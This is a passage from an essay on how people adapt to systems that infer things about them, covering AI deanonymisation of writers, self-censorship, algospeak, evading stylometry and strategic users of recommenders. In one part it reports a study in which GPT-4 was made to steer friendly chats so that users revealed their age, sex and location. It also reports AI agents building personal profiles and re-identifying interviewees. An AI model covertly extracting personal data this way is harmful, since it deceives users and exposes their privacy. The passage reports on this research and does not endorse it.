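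The results of the film task give people a reason to keep quiet. Using only their film reviews, the software identified 3 percent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, at the looser standard of one wrong guess in ten.

Writing style may be enough to identify some people. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished drafts into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she writes that it could also identify her from text she wrote in high school and from genres she had never published in. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), a friend got the same result on another computer, so the model was probably not using her account details. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026)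 quotes the columnist Megan McArdle on a similar test. The model needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother.

Piper and McArdle have published a great deal, so the model has probably learned their styles from many examples. *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.7 also recognised less famous bloggers, though it failed on one when the excerpt was much shorter. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that another model did worse than Opus 4.7 on the same samples, so the ability doesn't seem to improve steadily. None of these tests counted how often a model attributes somebody else's work to a famous writer. Piper notes that models usually gave her flattering wrong answers. A model that tends to guess well-known names will be right more often when well-known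 people test it.

An investigator can also start from a name. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a person's name and affiliation and assembles a profile from public sources. It got more than 90 percent of its facts right, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 per person. Many of the sources were pages that universities, employers or clubs had put up for their own purposes. Someone who stops posting still can't easily get such pages taken down, for example a list of scholarship winners at her old university.

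### Posts that people type and abandon

Das and Kramer's *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013) measured self-censorship among 3.9 million Facebook users over 17 days. It counted any text longer than five characters that someone typed but didn't post, as the Benton Institute's *71% of Facebook Users Engage in 'Self-Censorship'* (2013) explains. By that measure, 71 percent of users held something back at least once. HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds* adds that people abandoned 33 percent of the posts they began.

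The measure is crude because it counts people who stopped typing when their phone rang and misses those who decided to keep quiet before they started. It also doesn't show how much people would abandon if nobody were going to read it, which would be the natural baseline.

People abandoned posts more often than comments, and they abandoned status updates and posts to groups most often. Das and Kramer think that the perceived audience explains this. Someone who comments on a friend's photograph has a fair idea of who will read it, whereas a status update may reach her boss, her aunt and people she last saw at school. This explanation fits less well with the finding that people whose friends were more varied in age and politics generally abandoned less, since one might expect a mixed audience to make them more careful.

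### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about American surveillance of phone calls and internet use. Penney (2016), writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, asked whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He took a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, found the 48 matching articles, and collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled 81 million. He fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them.

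The trend lines show a sudden drop of just over 30 percent in views of the 48 articles. Without the article on Hamas, whose readership jumped during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 percent. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the drop and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15 percent that June, which leaves about 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain.

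Penney also compared the 30 articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive with articles about domestic security agencies, which should worry readers less. After a correction for how each month's views depend on the previous month's, views of the sensitive articles had fallen by 25 percent and views of the security agency articles by 7 percent. Without the correction, views of the security agency articles had fallen by about 19 percent, which makes the contrast much weaker. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as the one on bridges, hardly changed.

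The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's careful statistics but points out that he counted only desktop views. Readers were moving to their phones in these years, so almost any article would have seemed to lose readers. That shift might explain part of the slow decline after June 2013, but it is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in a single month.

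The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis as evidence in its lawsuit against the National Security Agency over the agency's surveillance. The government hired a statistician to respond. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) objects that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first story appeared. Penney's method can't detect this because it allows for only one change and places it in June. Salzberg mentions the Boston Marathon bombing, which happened that April, as one possible cause of the peak. He adds that pooling the articles hides large differences in their individual trends, and that data up to 2018 show no lasting decline.

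Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answers that pooling removes noise, and that the articles Salzberg singled out, such as those on Nigeria and Iran, worried hardly any survey respondents. The four most sensitive articles all fit Penney's hypothesis. One of them, on ammonium nitrate, had 138,363 views in April 2013, the month the chemical exploded at a fertiliser plant in Texas and killed 15 people. Views in March and May averaged 49,316. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found a drop.

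Both men were working for a side in a lawsuit, but Salzberg's point about timing is strong. News from Boston and Texas would have sent readers to these articles in April, and their interest would have faded by June whether or not Snowden had leaked anything. A smaller effect remains plausible. Marthews and Tucker, whose study design Penney adapted, had earlier found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Preibusch used data from Bing and found that people changed their behaviour at first but soon went back to their old habits.

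### Afraid of machines or of people?

The Facebook results mostly show people censoring themselves because of other people, rather than Facebook's software. Self-censorship varied with who would read the post. If fear of the software had been the main reason, people should have abandoned comments about as often as posts, since the software receives both. VOA's *Facebook Knows When We Self-Censor and What Makes Us Do It* dates the data to July 2012, so the Snowden revelations, which came later, can't have influenced them.

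Other people don't normally see what someone reads on Wikipedia, so any fear of reading about a topic must concern whoever monitors the traffic. But Penney's survey asked people whether they might get into trouble if the government found out, so it measured fear of what officials would do with the data. Even "improvised explosive device", the topic that worried people most, scored only 2.86 on a five-point scale.

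The distinction may matter less as strangers gain access to the same tools. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a case in which AI search tools had pieced together information about students. Many commenters felt violated and helpless, and objected that a stranger could now use a machine to assemble facts that had been harmless while scattered. To separate the two fears, a researcher would have to vary only who or what reads a post. The hiring experiments made this kind of comparison between AI and human assessors, but the Facebook and Wikipedia studies couldn't.

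*It's a Fair Game* (Zhang et al., 2024) examined what people disclose in conversations with chatbots, where the first reader is a machine. It drew on interviews with 19 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and on real conversations. Users weighed their privacy against how useful the answer would be, often misunderstanding what happened to their data, and the chatbots' humanlike manner encouraged them to reveal more. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how much users in general withhold.

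People may have reason to be careful about what they tell chatbots. Lermen and colleagues examined interviews in which scientists told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their work. Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews with some details removed. The researchers ran an AI agent on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed past research, and it appears to have identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. A malicious chatbot could also ask leading questions. In simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 steer a friendly chat towards users' age, sex and where they lived, and it guessed these correctly 59 percent of the time. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal the answers, so real people might reveal more or less. If people respond by telling chatbots less, developers will learn less from the conversations used to train AI about what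 people want.

### Words chosen for the moderator

People can use coded language to disguise their meaning from software while still reaching some readers. On TikTok and other video platforms, users write "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bean" for "lesbian" because they believe the ordinary word will get a video removed or shown to fewer people. This practice is called algospeak.

Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators tried to anticipate how the software would read their videos, while making sure their intended audience could still find them. They saw moderation as random, inaccurate, blind to context and biased against marginalised groups. Many tried to avoid what they considered wrongful removal of harmless videos, such as those about lesbian life.

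Interviews like these are good evidence of what creators believe, but much weaker evidence of what the platform does. A creator whose video gets few views can't easily tell whether a word caused it or the video was dull. If she switches to a coded term and her next video does well, she may credit the term. Like the job applicants who guessed that an AI prefers analysis to intuition, some users are probably avoiding words that the software never penalised.

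A code has to be easy enough for strangers to understand, so platforms can learn it too. Moderators see it in posts that users report, and can add it to a word list or label examples for retraining. Software that infers a word's meaning from the words around it can also detect that "unalive" appears where "kill" used to. Users then change the spelling again. Chancellor and colleagues documented this pattern in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that encourage eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users invented misspelled versions, which grew more elaborate over time.

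The misspelled tags may have given Instagram more information about the people using them than the original spellings did. All sorts of people might use a correctly spelled tag, including some who oppose what it stands for, but someone has to know the community to find its third misspelling. Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with the altered tags drew more engagement and contained more talk of self-harm. A code becomes less informative when it spreads widely, so once teenagers everywhere say "unalive" as a joke, a platform can infer little about any of them from the word.

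### Can people hide a trait without help?

To hide a trait, a person has to know which parts of her data give it away. Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, tested whether people know this, using 1,168 Americans recruited online. Some had to disguise a reviewer's sex by choosing three of eight words to replace with synonyms. Four of the words were strong clues for the software and four were weak. Others removed three of 16 photographs to hide the country where they were taken, or altered a small network of friends to hide a friendship. Participants could earn bonuses and learned after each attempt how well they had done.

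The participants did about as well as if they had chosen what to remove at random. Algorithms built for the purpose did much better. The participants could see some of the clues, since others in the study who had to guess the sex or the country did better than chance, but they seem not to have known which clues the software relied on. For example, a person might remove a photograph of a famous landmark when the software had learned more from the road markings in another photograph.

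The experiment may underestimate what people could do with their own writing, because participants worked on strangers' data and could make only three changes from a fixed menu. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt gave people more freedom in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012). Stylometry identifies authors by habits such as how long their sentences are and how often they use common words. The participants, who weren't professional writers and knew nothing about stylometry, wrote one passage while trying to hide their style and another in imitation of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. When they tried to hide their style, the software did about as well as guessing. The imitations fooled it up to 67 percent of the time, depending on the technique. Running a text through machine translation didn't work well.

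The two results are compatible, because someone who rewrites a whole passage changes hundreds of small habits at once and doesn't need to know which ones matter, as she would if she could change only three words. But the 2012 software mostly analyzed style. A writer who changes her style may still mention the hook turn, and Lermen's method relies heavily on such facts. A language model could now do the rewriting for her, as it does for people who want to get past AI-text detectors, and could look for revealing facts too, but she would have to trust its provider with the original.

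In a companion study, also from 2012, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained software to tell disguised passages from ordinary ones, and it scored 96.6 percent on a standard measure of accuracy. The software couldn't necessarily identify who had written a disguised passage, but knowing that someone had something to hide may be enough for an employer or a police force.

### When silence becomes evidence

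A website operator can learn from what users don't say, even though silence leaves no disguise to detect. Suppose that 100 of a site's 1,000 users have a trait they would like to keep private. Of these, 60 use a telling phrase, as do 90 users without the trait. Of the 150 users who use the phrase, 40 percent therefore have the trait. Among the 850 who never use it, 40 have the trait, or 4.7 percent, compared with 10 percent of all users.

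Suppose word spreads and 40 of the 60 stop using the phrase. The second row of the table shows the result. The other two rows show the results if some users without the trait also stop using it, and if everyone with the trait stops but nobody else does.

| Who stops using the phrase | Users of the phrase | Chance of the trait | Silent users | Chance of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 | 40% | 850 | 4.7% |
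| 40 with the trait | 110 | 18% | 890 | 9.0% |
| 40 with the trait and 60 without | 50 | 40% | 950 | 8.4% |
| All 60 with the trait | 90 | 0% | 910 | 11.0% |

When 40 people drop the phrase, it becomes much less incriminating, as they wanted, but not using it also becomes less reassuring. Users who don't use the phrase were less than half as likely as the average user to have the trait, and are now almost as likely. Once more than 50 of the 60 have stopped, users who don't use the phrase are more likely than average to have the trait, so avoiding it counts against them.

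In the third row, two thirds of each group have stopped using the phrase. It still means exactly what it did before because every group dropped it at the same rate, just as a ranking stays intact when everyone games it equally. But the operator sees it from far fewer people.

This mainly hurts the 810 people who don't have the trait and never used the phrase. They may be shy, busy or uninterested in the subject. Their behavior hasn't changed, but the operator's estimate of the chance that each of them has the trait has nearly doubled. If the operator investigates everyone whose estimated chance is above 8 percent, it would have investigated 150 people before the 40 went quiet, and would investigate all 1,000 afterwards. One of the 810 could lower her estimate only by saying something that people with the trait would not say, and they would then have a strong reason to start saying it too.

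## Steering recommendation algorithms

People who avoid revealing phrases want software to learn less about them, but users of music and video services usually want it to learn what they like, because that improves their recommendations. However, they may not want to be shown everything they like in proportion to how much they like it, so they have reason to hide some tastes and exaggerate others.

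### From clicks to preferences

A recommender infers a user's preferences from signals such as which items she clicks, likes, shares or skips, and how long she watches. The software uses these signals to predict how she would respond to items she hasn't seen, and shows her the ones that score highest. Many recommenders also use other people's behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering. If people who liked the same ten songs as she did also liked an eleventh, the software predicts that she will like it too.

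Recommenders are normally built on the assumption that a person's reaction to a video depends on the video, not on the software that chose it. Suppose a woman sees a cat video that would be worth 1 to her to watch. She believes that clicking on it would fill the next 20 places in her feed with cat videos worth 0.5 each, instead of a mixture of videos worth 0.6 each. The click would gain her 1 now and lose her 2 later, so she scrolls past, and the software records that she wasn't interested.

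### An experiment with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people look ahead in this way. The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. In two five-minute sessions, participants used a music player the researchers had built, and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player picked songs at random from 196 popular tracks, whatever the listener did, so any systematic difference between groups came from what the researchers had told them.

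The researchers told half of the participants that the software would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the software would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing about the weighting.

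People who had heard that likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time counted. The uninformed group fell about halfway between. The promise of personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within five seconds and click 6.9 more times on controls such as pause. They listened to each song for nearly a fifth less time, apparently to give the software more reactions to learn from.

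Participants might have been trying to please the researchers, who had just mentioned likes. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains the whole effect. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on the other controls, which the instructions never mentioned. Each person heard only one description of the study's purpose, so participants would have had trouble guessing what the researchers were comparing. The promise also increased ratings more among people who often use music services (4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for the rest), who presumably care more about good recommendations.

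This is good evidence about the effect of promising people recommendations, but less clear evidence about the effect of telling them that likes counted. If people rated more songs to get better recommendations, knowing that likes counted should have mattered most to those who had been promised some. The researchers found no clear sign of this. People may have been following habits from real music services, as the researchers suggest, or they may have done what the instructions seemed to ask.

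### What people say they do

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, on average labelling 47 percent as clearly describing such behaviour, 28 percent as not describing it and 25 percent as unclear. The 47 percent is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, which may have prompted people to agree.

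A more direct survey produced higher numbers. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* Of these, 92 thought their actions affected what they would be shown, 68 had deliberately interacted with something to get more of it, and 62 had deliberately avoided something to get less. Participants in both studies came from online research panels, so they may be more aware of software than most people.

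One participant in the music study hated a Blink-182 song but pressed "like" on it anyway, because they loved the band and punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Several kept separate accounts or used private browsing so that a friend's link or an embarrassing search wouldn't affect what they were shown later. One person pressed "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they liked, and left videos playing in an empty room, hoping to stay unpredictable.

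The Blink-182 fan is hard to classify. Although the like is false as a report about the song, the software can still learn something true from it about the listener's taste in music. The lender learns nothing comparable from a borrower who adds surnames to her contacts. The person who leaves videos playing is more like the borrower, and a platform that sees only clicks can't easily tell which kind of user it has.

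Some people may also try to keep recommendation algorithms from changing their tastes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose so that repeated exposure doesn't change what they like.

### A game between a user and a platform

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) treats the interaction between a platform and its user as a repeated game. The platform moves first by committing to an algorithm for choosing recommendations and a set of models, each describing a kind of user. The user knows both and decides how she will respond to every item. The platform then recommends an item, she responds, and the platform updates its belief about which model describes her. These three steps repeat indefinitely.

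The platform updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each model by how likely the user's response is under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A naive user does whatever she enjoys most at each step, while a strategic user chooses the responses that will give her the best feed in the long run. Since the strategic user doesn't mind how soon the better feed arrives, the platform can't remove her incentive to act strategically by waiting before it uses her data.

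In strategic classification, an operator publishes a rule and applicants respond. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses this order, so the user commits to a way of engaging and the platform adapts to her. This order may be more realistic for someone who keeps the same habits for months while the platform keeps retraining.

In an example adapted from the 2023 paper, a platform has ten horror films and ten comedies, and earns 1 for each click. A woman likes five of the horror films and three of the comedies. She gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 by clicking on one she doesn't. The platform has three models of a user: a horror fan, who clicks on 99 percent of horror films and never on a comedy; a comedy fan, who does the reverse; and an omnivore, who clicks on 99 percent of all films. It mostly recommends films that its favoured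 model predicts she would click on, with an occasional random film.

If she is naive, she clicks on all eight films she likes. Her first click on a comedy rules out her being a horror fan, and her first click on a horror film rules out her being a comedy fan. The platform therefore classifies her as an omnivore and shows her both genres equally, so she likes 40 percent of what it recommends. If she never clicks on a comedy, the platform classifies her as a horror fan and shows her horror, of which she likes 50 percent. Both she and the platform are better off, because she clicks on 50 percent of its recommendations instead of 40.

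### When steering helps the platform

The example illustrates the first main result of Cen and colleagues. If the algorithm stays fixed and the interests of the user and the platform are sufficiently aligned, the platform does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one. The strategic user knows that the platform's models are too crude to describe her accurately, so she picks the available description that serves her best.

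The condition about interests is important. The paper mentions Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides they would normally accept, having learned that the company's algorithm doesn't penalise frequent cancellations. This is also strategic, but it probably doesn't help Uber.

Users can also improve recommendations for other people. The software may simplify its table of users and items by keeping only the strongest patterns, which can erase the tastes of a small group. Its members then get popular items they don't want. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, mainstream users can fix this by exaggerating how much they like a niche item. The pattern then becomes strong enough for the software to keep, and the niche group gets its item. If the mainstream users don't exaggerate too much, their own recommendations stay the same.

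The researchers also simulated this with data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign involved 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books, and few real campaigns could recruit so many. In their survey of 100 people, 32 had tried to influence what others were shown by interacting with something or avoiding it. An organised group could use the same method to make an item appear less often in recommendations.

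### Data from one algorithm and behaviour under another

The second main result is about what happens when the platform makes a change. Suppose it considers hiding films it regards as toxic, which happen to be the five horror films the woman likes and the seven comedies she dislikes. She has never clicked on any of the eight films that would remain, so judging by her record, the platform would lose all her clicks.

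In fact, three of the eight are comedies she likes. Once her favourite horror films are gone, she has no reason to hide her taste in comedy, so she clicks on all three. The platform then classifies her as a comedy fan, and she clicks on nearly everything it shows her. The record correctly described her behaviour under the old algorithm but was a poor guide to her tastes.

More detailed models don't necessarily solve this. Cen and colleagues prove that even a platform whose models can describe almost any pattern of behaviour may make very bad predictions about an algorithm only slightly different from the current one, because a small change can make a user switch strategies. They prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. If users were naive, the same platform could predict the effect of any reasonably well-behaved change as precisely as it liked.

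This also makes it harder to interpret a trial of a new algorithm. If users click "like" more often under the new version, they may be happier with it or working harder to correct it. A developer who trains an AI assistant on people's reactions to an earlier assistant could face the same ambiguity.

Data from one setting may not apply in another, even when nobody is acting strategically. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. In a randomised experiment, this increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had previously shown some users too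 little celebrity content to discover that they liked it, and that the campaign supplied the missing data.

That platform could fill the gap in its data by showing people something new, but this works less well with a strategic user. If the platform shows the horror fan more comedies to check whether she likes them, she will ignore those too, and the platform will become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

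### How a richer model can do worse

Now suppose the platform keeps all 20 films but adds a fourth model, of someone who clicks on 40 percent of films regardless of genre. This matches the share of films the woman likes, which is eight out of 20. One might expect the platform to do at least as well as before.

With only three models, she could pass as a horror fan despite ignoring half of the horror films, because the other models fitted even less well. The fourth model, which gives her a 0.4 chance of clicking on a film of either genre, fits better. In an even mixture of the genres, four typical films would be a horror film she clicks on, a horror film she ignores and two comedies she ignores. The horror-fan model gives this sequence a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 × 1, or about 0.01, while the fourth model gives it 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.086. Every four such films therefore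 multiply the odds of the fourth model over the horror-fan model by almost nine, and the platform ends up showing her both genres equally.

| Models | What she clicks on | What she is shown | Share she clicks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | All the films she likes | Both genres | 40% |
| Three | Only the horror films she likes | Horror | 50% |
| Four | Only the horror films she likes | Both genres | 25% |
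| Four | All the films she likes | Both genres | 40% |

To keep her horror feed, she would have to click on about eight of the ten horror films, including three she dislikes. That isn't worth it, so she goes back to clicking on everything she likes. The platform's click rate falls from 50 to 40 percent because it added a model that describes her better. With a naive user, the new model would have made no difference.

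The new model describes how often she clicks but leaves out genre, which she was using to steer. A platform that could model her response to each film separately would avoid the problem in this example, because it could learn to show her only the eight films she likes. A smaller improvement can take away a user's means of steering without benefiting her.

### From likes to viewing time

If users choose their likes strategically, a platform may look for a signal that users don't think about. Cen and colleagues imagine that Facebook starts measuring how long people spend on each post, and that users find out and begin to control their scrolling as well.

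Facebook did add viewing time, but it gave a different reason. In *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, Facebook engineers Yu and Tas (2015) explain that people often want to see a post about a serious event but not like it or comment on it. Because a slow connection can also keep someone on a post, the company looked for posts on which a person spent significantly more time than on most others. Facebook then began to predict how long someone would spend reading an article after clicking on it, not counting loading time (*More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, 2016). These announcements describe how Facebook tried to make its signal more complete, and don't show that it was responding to strategic likes.

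They also told users about the new signal, and some people act on such knowledge. One participant in the music study reported quickly leaving anything uninteresting, because lingering might bring more of it. Such behavior may make viewing time more informative, since people who want to be understood will leave dull items sooner and stay longer with good ones. The experiment found only weak evidence of this. Listening times varied somewhat more among people who had been told that listening time counted, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

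Viewing time is probably harder to manipulate than likes. A false like takes one click, but faking interest in a long video means letting it play, and hiding interest means not watching to the end. Even so, in the music study, people who expected recommendations moved on from songs sooner, so a short listening time partly reflected their wish to train the software quickly.

### Trustworthy algorithms

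Cen and colleagues suggest that platforms should give users less reason to be strategic, instead of looking for signals that users haven't noticed. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. She can't do better in the long run by being strategic than by behaving naively.
2. Behaving naively gives her an average benefit of at least κ.

The second condition excludes algorithms that are useless to her. If a platform showed only videos that everyone hates, nobody could gain by being strategic, but nobody would want to use it.

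The paper recommends two ways to move towards this. A platform can offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. The woman in the example could then choose a horror feed when she wanted horror, and click on a comedy elsewhere without affecting that feed. The platform can also make it easy for her to report when it has her preferences wrong. If complaining takes less effort than months of careful clicking, and the platform acts on complaints, she has little reason to choose her clicks so carefully.

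Both suggestions are sensible, but the definition depends on what the algorithm does, while people act on what they believe it does. In the game, the user knows the algorithm and the platform can't secretly change it. The paper explicitly sets aside how trustworthy a platform seems. In the music study, a sentence or two of information changed people's behaviour even though the music player always chose songs in the same way. A platform that meets both conditions could therefore still collect strategic data if users don't believe it, and a false assurance could lead users to produce natural data on a platform that fails them.

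A user would have to believe that the platform will interpret her natural behaviour correctly, both now and in the future. The belief about the future is harder to justify, because the definition covers only the current algorithm, while the platform wants reliable data largely to train or choose the next one. If she expects her old clicks to feed an algorithm that may serve her worse, she has a reason to be careful now. She may also worry about who else will see her data, and a better feed doesn't address that. One participant in the music study searched for embarrassing things only in private browsing mode, expecting to see related adverts otherwise.

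It is also unclear who could verify that an algorithm is trustworthy. A user sees only the feed that her own behaviour produced, though she could open a second account and behave differently there. An outside auditor with access to the algorithm would still need to know how much each person benefits from it, which nobody observes directly. An algorithm could be trustworthy for some users and not for others, since the films that suit a typical horror fan may not suit the woman in the example.

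The platform could repeat the music experiment on its own users by telling a random group that likes now count for more and seeing whether the group changes how it uses likes. If people trusted their feeds, they should hardly react. But the platform would be evaluating itself, and the test covers only the first condition. Users who had given up trying to influence a bad feed would also hardly react.

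## How the operators of inference systems respond

Lenders and employers can rarely offer a trustworthy algorithm, one that gives people no reason to distort their signals, because applicants want the loan or the job however the scoring works. Most operators instead try to keep their inferences accurate as people adapt. They can refit the model to the new behaviour, hide the scoring rule, account for people's reactions when designing it, or switch to signals that are harder to fake. Governments can also forbid either the evasion or the inference.

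### Retraining

Operators usually respond by refitting the model on recent data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated refitting settles on a stable model. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. Gaming is one way this can happen, but it can also happen without any cheating. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

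Suppose a lender predicts how many days late its borrowers will pay, and charges more when it expects longer delays. The charges make it harder to pay on time, so the average delay is 10 days plus half the current prediction. Before the lender acts on any prediction, the delay averages 10 days, so the first model predicts 10. Once the lender sets its charges by that model, the average rises to 15. The retrained model predicts 15, and the average rises to 17.5. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20, where the process settles because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

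If e is 1.2, the predictions go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and never settle, because each correction causes a larger change than the one before.

The general condition for retraining to settle is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. β, which was the weight on a signal in the linear model, is now how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss, the penalty for errors. γ is how sharply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. The condition requires people's reaction to a new model to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. When the condition holds, the distance to the stable model after each round of retraining is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. For squared error, β and γ are equal, which gives the limit of 1 in the lender's case. When the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but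 Perdomo and colleagues construct cases where it doesn't.

Sometimes no stable prediction exists. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends a back road to drivers leaving a concert. If enough of them follow the advice, the back road jams and the prediction is wrong. An app that always recommended whichever road was faster last time could switch back and forth between the two roads all night.

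### What a stable rule is worth

The lender's stable prediction of 20 days is accurate, but the lender causes half of that delay. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

A stable rule may not have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same example works with loans. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, and 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would repay if the lender made no predictions. For every 10 points that the lender's prediction for a group is above or below 50 percent, that group's repayment rate moves 3 points in the same direction, because borrowers with higher predicted repayment get cheaper credit.

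The stable rule predicts repayment rates of about 64 percent for the first group and 36 percent for the second, and is right on average about both. The rule with the smallest squared error predicts 75 and 25 percent, but the actual rates under that rule are 67.5 and 32.5 percent, so it is wrong about both groups. Its error is still about 2 percent smaller than the stable rule's, because its exaggerated predictions push the groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. But the second group repays less often than under the stable rule, so it isn't obvious which rule a decent lender should want.

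Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best rules lie close together if the loss is well behaved and people react weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be informative. In one version of its example, the model is a single number θ, the data equal 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data. At θ = 1, the data equal 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. The best θ for those data is 0.75, so the operator retrains to that value. The data then fall to about 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. Further retraining moves θ toward 0, where the loss is 0, the worst available, even though each step chooses the best θ for the data just collected. The paper compares a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem sound only because of the people around them.

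Operators retrain anyway because stability is easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that you can check whether a rule is stable using only the data it produces, but to check whether it is the best rule, you have to know what the data would look like under every other rule.

Retraining can also look successful when it isn't, if the operator checks only how well the rule fits its training data. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the later version of the paper that proposed strategy-robust rules, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulate a population in which half the people find signals ten times as easy to manipulate as the other half do. A standard rule has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. After one retraining, these errors are 1.9 and about 1,490. After another, the rule returns to roughly where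 it started, and it is still oscillating after a thousand rounds.

They chose those numbers to make manipulation severe. In simulations based on real phone users in Kenya, retraining did nearly as well as a strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for predictions of income, but for predictions of intelligence, the retrained rule ended up worse than if nobody had retrained it.

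### Secrecy

Hiding the rule discourages gaming because people have to guess what it rewards. Someone who doesn't know whether a lender rewards or penalises texting can't be sure that sending more texts will help, and if she dislikes risk, she may not change how much she texts.

But secret rules leak, and a single person can work one out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A lender that publishes its rule can at least plan for gaming from the start, whereas this one had months of reassuring data.

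Secrecy also stops people from correcting mistakes in their records or learning what would make them better borrowers, which is partly why European law requires some disclosure. Secrecy can hurt the operator too, because people who don't know the rule may act on a false guess, as job applicants do when they play down their intuition because an AI is assessing them.

Measuring how much secrecy helps requires applying the same rule to similar people and disclosing it to only some of them. Björkegren and colleagues did this in Kenya while testing an alternative to secrecy.

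### Training a rule to expect gaming

A standard learning method picks the weights that best fit the behaviour in its data. A strategy-robust method predicts how people would change their behaviour in response to each possible set of weights, then picks the set with the smallest error on the changed behaviour. When there is one signal, and people differ in their ability to game it in a way that is unrelated to their natural behaviour, this leads to the reduced weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend. With several signals, the method can also move weight from those that are easy to fake to those that aren't.

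The extra step requires an estimate of how hard each signal is to change, which ordinary data don't contain. Björkegren and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Participants installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. The app resembled a digital lender's, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. Each week, participants opened the app to see a new "challenge", and the researchers paid them their earnings by mobile money.

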